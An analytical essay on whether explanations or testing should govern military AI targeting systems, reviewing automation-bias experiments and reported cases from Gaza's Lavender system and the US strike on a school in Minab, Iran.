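Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medical AI should be treated the same way, since choosing a less accurate system for the sake of an explanation can leave patients undiagnosed. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) sets out this argument and a more demanding version by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who hold that a reliable system needs more than good test results. A program that predicted criminality from faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. By the same standard, someone would have to justify using link A before testing began.

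In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that explanations of weapon systems are valuable mainly to the engineers who design them and find their faults. People using a system in combat need to predict when it will go wrong, which he thinks they learn by training with it. He compares them to the handlers of combat dogs, who cannot see into a dog's mind but know when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog and doubts that a written description would help a stranger do the same.

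Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. Short ones may omit what matters, long ones take time that soldiers lack, and commanders may treat having an explanation as a formality. As an example of what goes wrong without good teamwork, he cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, rather than the system's opacity.

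The argument is strongest when users can see the system's mistakes. Wood finds out within seconds whether Buddy was after food, but an officer who approves names from a list may never learn whether the dead men were fighters. A year of working with the system could therefore make her more confident without making her better at spotting its mistakes.

Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to keep false positives low, even if they miss more real targets. Those assumptions are reasonable for a philosophical argument, but a commander who wants a longer target list can lower the threshold. A writer for The Forge, an Australian defence education site, adds that commanders who cannot explain a system's conclusion fall short of the standards of justification in military doctrine. Good test results would justify using the system in general, but they would not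 explain why it picked a particular person.

### What testing would have to achieve in a war

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that performance statistics can replace explanations when people can define the outcome completely and can accept waiting for some bad outcomes to count. Automatic landing systems for aircraft come close to meeting these conditions, since everyone can recognise a crash. Explanation is better suited to problems where the aims are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

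Targeting people fits the second description much better. Lawyers disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group, phone records may belong to someone else, and bad outcomes appear only after civilians have died. If officers then record those civilians as fighters, the count of bad outcomes will be wrong.

Good test results can also mislead even when the truth is known. In the heart-attack study, all ten models initially scored about 0.89, in line with dozens of earlier papers. But two of their inputs, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often come after a heart attack. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed those inputs, every model lost about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap that remained between the best and worst models. More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem, because the test records contained those inputs too, so somebody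 had to examine how the inputs came to be recorded.

A watch-list entry in a military file could mislead in the same way, because it records a suspicion that analysts already held.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. At the single threshold the researchers set, the explainable boosting machine detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. A targeting model could similarly perform well overall but badly in one district.

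The models held up when applied unchanged to the following year's survey, with scores moving by no more than 0.002. But in a war, if it takes a month to check whether 100 recommendations were correct and the group changes its phone habits every fortnight, the test result is out of date by the time it arrives. The closest medical parallel is an antibiotic, which can pass its trials and then stop working as bacteria become resistant.

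In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reject the choice between testing and explanation. They note that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because some tools can fail in ways that users need to understand. They also report that developers discard most medical models before any trial, after explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. This supports Wood's view that explanations help engineers, and it also means that fewer bad systems reach trials on people.

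### The comparison with human analysts

The alternative to software is usually an analyst, who also makes mistakes. Before the Takhar strike, American analysts merged two men's identities without any statistical model being involved. Wood writes that "humans are opaque", and Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards.

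It would therefore be unfair to reject software merely because nobody can fully explain it. In one respect software is easier to question than an analyst. If the original inputs were stored, an engineer can delete link B, run the model again and see exactly what changes, whereas an analyst can't forget the phone number and judge the man afresh. But an analyst can answer unanticipated questions, such as whether she considered that the group might be for a football club, and she can go and find out whether it is.

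To show that a system identifies fighters more accurately than analysts, an armed force would need to give both the same files, from the population where it plans to use the system. Other investigators would have to determine whether each person was a fighter without knowing what the system or the analysts had concluded. They would also have to check some people whom neither had picked, to estimate how many fighters both had missed.

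The sample would have to be large. Suppose the analysts and the system each name 100 people, and 80 of the analysts' names and 88 of the system's are correct. Treating the two lists as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in the analysts' favour to 18 in the system's. With 1,000 names each and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 5 to 11 points in the system's favour.

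Even a system that is clearly more accurate than human analysts might not kill fewer civilians, because it may name many more people. If analysts produce 500 names at 80% precision, 100 of those people are not members of the targeted group. A system that produces 10,000 names at 88% precision wrongly puts 1,200 people at risk, twelve times as many, despite its lower error rate.

Outsiders can check little of this. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that Israel has provided little information about how the systems it has used in Gaza work.

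### When a person has to use the output

Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter, but argues that this is a reason to want explanations. A person makes the final decision, so its accuracy can differ from the system's. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 86% of the time, but people did no better with its help (53.9%) than without it (55.5%), mostly because they kept their own answers when the AI disagreed. In another study, professional recruiters assisted by a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those assisted by one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

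An explanation that made errors easier to spot could help with both problems. It could also help people correct the system later, since fixing a mistake usually requires knowing something about its cause. Buijsman admits that common methods such as feature attribution have shown little benefit so far, and that his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better decisions overall. His argument therefore best supports the claim that an armed force should test the officer and the system together, since testing the system alone cannot measure how many wrong recommendations end in an attack.

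He would prefer to use AI to help people decide what to check. One medical system he describes suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors can then justify their conclusion from the test results without mentioning the AI. A military version might suggest that the most useful thing for the officer to check is when the phone number changed hands. If she then decided to recommend an attack, she would have to justify it with what she had found.

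Buijsman also describes an insurer whose software approves straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to staff, who assess them without its advice. The equivalent in targeting would be software that could remove people from consideration but never nominate them as targets. It would wrongly clear some fighters, and analysts would still need to review the remaining files carefully, because an analyst who knows that the software did not clear someone may start out suspecting him.

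## What experiments show about people reviewing machine advice

An officer who reviews recommendations can make two opposite mistakes. She can approve an attack on a civilian because the system gave him a score of 0.95, or reject a correct recommendation because it came from software. Psychologists have studied both mistakes since at least the 1990s, mostly outside the military. A few recent experiments use tasks that are more like targeting.

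### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and it leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer might not look for a clinic next to the target because the software did not flag one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

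Researchers can't tell how carefully someone reviews a machine's advice just from how often they agree with it. An officer who approves 95 of 100 recommendations may be careless, or she may have a very good system. To tell the difference, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, including some where the machine's advice is wrong.

Real accidents are harder to diagnose. Wood blamed the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* partly on overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the same disaster as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output.

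### Civilians deciding whether to fire

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked civilians to imagine operating an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

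The robot told participants that it could be wrong. They did not know that its answers were random, and nobody told them after each round whose answer had been right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
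| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants went against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online. They were somewhat more reluctant to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text.

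Some of this deference was reasonable, because the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Participants also had little chance to discover that its advice was random. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in four or five of the 12 rounds, and the random one disagreed in six. The troubling result is that people assumed an unfamiliar machine was competent and acted on that assumption in a task about killing.

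*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the researchers said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

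That rate includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the drone experiment. When such rounds are included, Holbrook's participants changed about 30% of their answers in the laboratory and 35% online.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied who follows an AI's advice. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice in about 20% of cases, those with a moderate background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

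All these figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice has shown no bias, so the curve describes people's willingness to follow an AI better than their tendency to follow it when it is wrong.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier participants who were of similar age and had also attended university. For rounds in which the features were visible enough to check and the AI was wrong, they estimate from their model that cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how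 often civilians switched.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before tools such as ChatGPT became common. The cadets also knew more about AI and scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the gap, though other differences could still explain it.

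Their second finding, that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, is less convincing. They report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of these easier rounds. But they counted everyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it, and the totals suggest that this includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

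The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues. They built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

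This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. For example, officers might approve 80% of the strikes that analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes, when half of the proposals from each source are wrong. They would trust the software less than the analysts but still approve far too many of its recommendations.

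Two other studies found that the machine made no special difference. In one, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot. Software that labelled the people and objects on the screen did not significantly affect their choices, at least in simple scenes where they trusted their own eyes. The researchers conclude that some of the alarm about such software is premature and that some of the optimism may also be unfounded.

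Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After their adviser sent a short written recommendation for the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed civilians, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. When a second short message recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The choice had no correct answer, so the study measured influence rather than error. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again.

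### What a simulation leaves out

Nobody could die in any of these experiments, and a careless answer had little or no consequence for the participant. An officer facing real stakes might be more careful, or fear and anger might make her less careful. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, and they recommend further work with people who have relevant expertise.

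Civilian samples have a further weakness because soldiers are better trained and work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows that instruction may approve wrong targets without any bias of her own, and a survey of individuals working alone would not detect this.

The tasks also differ from reviewing a file. A participant in the aircraft experiment can compare a tail with a picture and decide in seconds. The officer reviewing the man with links A and B needs records that may not be on her screen. The aircraft and drone experiments measured whether people resist bad advice, but not whether they look for missing records.

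Some errors occur before any reviewer is involved. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software filters out competing possibilities and presents a single best target, leaving the commander nothing to choose between. An experiment that presents one recommendation at a time cannot detect this problem, because the researchers have already decided what the participant will see.

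### Whether explanations improve decisions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results:

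| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows why relative skill may matter. An AI with 73% accuracy worked with people on two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

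Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An average effect of zero can result from helpful and harmful effects that cancel out, and the results varied widely between experiments.

Explanations can do harm by making people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, review several experiments that found this effect. In one, the presence of an explanation increased trust regardless of its quality. This can raise accuracy if the AI is usually better than the person, because the person interferes less. But the person then contributes very little as a safeguard, and Fok and Weld call it naive to describe her role as meaningful oversight.

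A highlighted passage can persuade a reader to accept a wrong answer. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words will agree with the mistake. The man's score could mislead the officer in the same way if the software highlighted the man's contact with fighters and the officer did not read on to find that they were all discussing football.

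### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and highlights it. Finding the route might take minutes, but a person can follow the highlighted line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the AI would not allow that check.

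They sorted 29 earlier experimental results by this test. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification, and the two together never did better than either alone. In the remaining three, they did better together even though the explanation did not allow verification, but they also did so when people saw only the advice and the AI's confidence. In the maze study, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the highlighted route made people more likely to rely on the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

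The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. This risks circular reasoning, since researchers might call an explanation verifiable because it helped. Later experiments are a fairer test of the claim.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compares two kinds of help for people working with an imperfect AI, using data from 180 people. Some saw a one-sentence reason for the AI's suggestion, which always supported the suggestion even when it was wrong. Others saw information about the situation that the AI had used. Both groups agreed on final decisions equally often, but those who saw the situational information relied less on bad suggestions and were better at identifying when the AI was wrong. Some of the data came from the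 researchers' earlier experiments, so the groups were not all compared in a single randomised experiment.

The meta-analysis's result may depend on whether participants learned the correct answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate rests on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero.

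The difference between those conditions is larger than chance would easily explain, but none of these experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

If the finding holds, Fok and Weld's claim is too narrow. A person can verify one answer, as with the maze, or she can learn over many cases which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes. An officer might learn, for instance, that recommendations based mainly on old phone numbers are usually wrong. But she can learn this only if somebody investigates the cases and tells her the results, instead of recording everyone killed as a fighter.

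The Israeli experiment shows how hard it is to judge an explanation without knowing the right answer. More detailed information eliminated the difference in willingness to approve strikes recommended by software and by human analysts. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explainable features reduced aversion to the software and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader's comment there describes the added detail as three points of source data, which could help an officer verify a target if she can look up the records. But the reported result is greater acceptance of the software relative to human analysts, and whether that is an improvement or a danger depends on how good the software's recommendations were.

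For the man with links A and B, a chart dividing 0.95 between the links fails the maze test. A phone company record showing that the number was reassigned two years after the fighter gave it up comes much closer to passing. The record can reveal a mistake about the phone number, but that mistake does not prove that the man is a civilian, just as a highlighted route that hits a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

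### What changes a reviewer's performance

**Time and workload.** These experiments provide little direct evidence that hurried people check less, although it seems obvious that they would. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were three or four percentage points more likely to switch, but those rounds combined shorter time limits with more obscured aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The researchers relied on earlier studies for that effect instead of testing it again. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress would increase trust in a machine, but their task was not especially stressful.

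Uncertainty had a clear effect in the laboratory. People who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had started with average confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who changed it. A rushed or overloaded officer may be less sure of her own judgement and therefore easier to sway. She may also have too little time to check the recommendation. If she has 20 files and an hour, she has three minutes for each, and a call to a phone company may take longer.

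A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In most of the experiments above, the advice was wrong far more often than an armed force would knowingly accept. In the aircraft and drone tasks, it was wrong about half the time.

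Suppose reviewers catch 60% of mistakes in a test where 300 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, but only 30% in daily use, where 50 of 1,000 are wrong. They miss 120 mistakes in the test and 35 in daily use. The more accurate recommendations still lead to less harm, but a commander who expected reviewers to keep catching 60% would have predicted only 20 missed mistakes in daily use.

Expertise helps people review machine advice, but less than one might hope. The 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

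| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong, although they were doing their own job and had the evidence in front of them.

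Expertise does not always make people more sceptical of machine advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students assessed advice about cyber threats. They tended to disagree with advice labelled as coming from an AI, but those who knew more about security agreed more often. Their agreement could reflect good judgement if the advice was sound.

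People who work with a system can also pick up its mistakes. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the advice away. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning reduced this effect. Wood's argument that soldiers learn a system's failings by training with it therefore depends on somebody showing them when it fails. Otherwise, an officer could learn the system's errors and repeat them on files it had never scored.

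Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an explanation before making up their own minds became anchored to it, adjusting too little from that starting point. Forming an opinion first should help, and it also lets researchers see what the advice changed.

Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's advice is not enough on its own. Participants in the drone, aircraft and moral-dilemma experiments all did this, and many still abandoned their judgement within moments of receiving the advice. An officer who sees the recommendation first has no earlier judgement of her own to defend.

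## How recommendations have been reviewed in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Researchers who run experiments know which recommendations were wrong, but in a war the public seldom does. Armed forces publish little about how their officers review targets, and most of the detail comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Former users of an Israeli system have described how they reviewed its recommendations in Gaza, but the army disputes their accounts. In Iran the mistake is well documented, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Counts of strikes and deaths exist for Somalia, but there is no public list of the strikes that involved software.

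### Gaza: the officers' account

Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people, became widely known in April 2024, when Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) cautioned that their claims remained unverified.

The officers told Abraham that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It had learned from records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

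Abraham's examples of Lavender's possible inputs come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, who argued for building a machine of this kind. The commander suggested looking for people who share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or who often change their phone or address. Abraham does not give a confirmed list of inputs, and the book does not mention Lavender by name, so the system may not have relied on these signs.

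One officer said Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. The total changed with the threshold for marking someone and with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

Before the war and in its first two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Then, on this account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90% were connected to Hamas. After this check, the army approved general use of the lists.

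If the staff found 270 correct names out of 300, the 95% interval would run from about 86% to 93%, and between 2,600 and 5,100 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so some people with a connection to it may have been civilians. The result also would not apply to a longer list that the army drew up later under a looser definition.

The officers said that after the approval, nobody had to find out why the system had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, dealt with dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". He checked that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

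This check would catch a phone a fighter had given his wife, but not one he had given his son or brother. According to the same officer, phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. In the fictional case, the man with the reissued phone number would have passed the check because he is male.

A mistake could also kill the people around him. According to The Conversation's summary of Abraham's reporting, another system, Where's Daddy?, monitored people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

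### How the officers defended it

Some of Abraham's sources thought the arrangement reasonable. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and grieving or angry analysts may well mistake civilians for fighters. This is a reason to use the software to choose names, but it does not explain why officers shouldn't then look at the records.

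Another source argued that verifying a target was worth an intelligence officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. The Conversation reports that an officer similarly said reviewing every target was not feasible.

Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts working eight-hour days could finish the ten-minute checks in roughly 15 days. Ten minutes would not settle every case, and an army at war also needs its analysts for other work, but the length of the list alone could not justify skipping the check.

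The officers' account also differs from a typical case of automation bias, because they told Abraham that the army had in effect instructed them to treat Lavender's output as an order. If that is true, they checked too little mainly because of their instructions, and choosing more sceptical officers would not have made much difference.

### What the Israeli military says

The military denies the central claim. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and does not try to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described its software as information management tools that help analysts collect and study intelligence from several sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

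Part of this dispute may be about words. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, compares software that gathers data for targeting to a specialised search engine and finds the accounts partly compatible. If a program combines files and sorts them by their resemblance to those of known fighters, a spokesman might call it a research tool, while the officer who receives the list might say it identifies militants.

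Comparing the software to a database also supports Israel's legal argument that it needs no special precautions if staff verify each recommended target as they would any other. The law of war does not forbid searching a database, so the argument depends on staff carrying out that verification.

A 20-second check of a person's sex is hard to reconcile with an independent examination, however one describes the software. But the military's account of its rules and the officers' account of their work could both be true if units ignored the rules under pressure. The six officers may also have served in atypical places or weeks. Computer logs could settle much of the disagreement by showing how long each file stayed open, which records the officer read and how many names officers refused.

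Later reporting has revealed more about who died than about how officers approved the strikes. The 2025 investigation of the army's database found far fewer named fighters among the dead than commanders had reported. It did not trace those deaths to Lavender's list, so it cannot confirm or refute the 90% figure.

### Minab: an old record of a building

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while parents were on their way to collect their children. Most of the dead were children. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths, state media reported 168, and UN investigators reported at least 156.

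By mid-September the Trump administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

The history of the site is much more certain, because journalists could check it in satellite images. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues for the New York Times, reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The article also reports that watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) adds that a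 play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A Reuters investigation, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and had been online for years.

The American target database was out of date. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency maintains it, and it holds thousands of possible enemy locations. According to the Washington Post, each location has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For Minab, the responsible agency was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war.

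People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues that the agency's "target coding" still labelled the school a military target when the coding reached Central Command. Officers there used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike. One of The Washington Post's sources said that officials had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not tell whether officials had confused it with the school.

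The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a July CNN report in which a source said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but that the findings never reached the database. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the inquiry said that at least some intelligence analysts had identified the changes, but that the main targeting database did not include them. The two reports could describe the same event, if the analysts were reading the tool's output, but neither establishes this.

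When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are also supposed to compare them with newer pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Barnes and colleagues report that nobody had done so, and that investigators did not yet know why. One possible reason, Barnes and colleagues write, is that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles.

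### What Maven did

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. In the Iran campaign, the American version used Claude, Anthropic's language model.

The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Neither company would comment for the article. No public evidence shows that Maven was the first to propose the school. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that he would be surprised if the building had not been on an older list, since the United States had spent decades preparing for a war with Iran.

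Investigators considered whether AI was to blame. Officials told Barnes and colleagues in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that an ordinary human mistake was more probable. They also said that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for software, listing compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with the outdated intelligence and the wrong classification.

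These accounts can be reconciled. Software may have played no part in creating the false entry but still helped it reach a missile crew faster, along with thousands of other entries. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that the speed and scale of the campaign might have kept older targets from being rechecked.

People approved the target at Minab, though nobody has said publicly who they were. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision was therefore probably true of Minab. But a reviewer in this process can easily assume that somebody else has checked the facts. Barnes and colleagues recall that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.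 George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

### Why an explanation might not have exposed the error

If Maven had shown the reviewer why it recommended the building, a faithful feature attribution might have given most of the credit to the military classification in the database and the rest to the building's position beside a naval base. The explanation would have been accurate. But the reviewer would have seen nearly the same chart for every other building on the block, including the ones that really were military, and would have had no reason to examine the school more closely.

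A counterfactual explanation, such as "not recommended if the database did not list this as a military site", would have been slightly more useful because it points to the entry that was wrong. But the same explanation would have appeared beside thousands of correct targets, and a reviewer who treated it as a reason to check the entry would have had to check them all.

The school differed from those other targets because recent pictures contradicted its database entry. If the model had received those pictures as inputs and given them little weight, an explanation could have revealed the conflict. According to CNN's source, however, the tool that detected the changes was separate from the database. An explanation cannot show an input that the model never received. The date an analyst last confirmed the entry would have been a better warning, and a system can display that date without explaining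 the model's output.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that the biggest challenge was supplying a model with current and accurate data. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) likewise treats the strike as an intelligence failure, in which the school was still labeled a military target even though it was visible in openly available images.

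### The inquiries and their critics

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of three independent experts, published the fullest official report on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school was the intended point of impact. Two munitions hit it a short time apart. After the first hit, children went upstairs, where the second killed many of them.

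Amnesty International also concluded that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. If both are right, the missiles worked as intended and the mistake was in the choice of target.

The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. A White House spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. The replies AP reported include no other explanation of how the school came to be hit.

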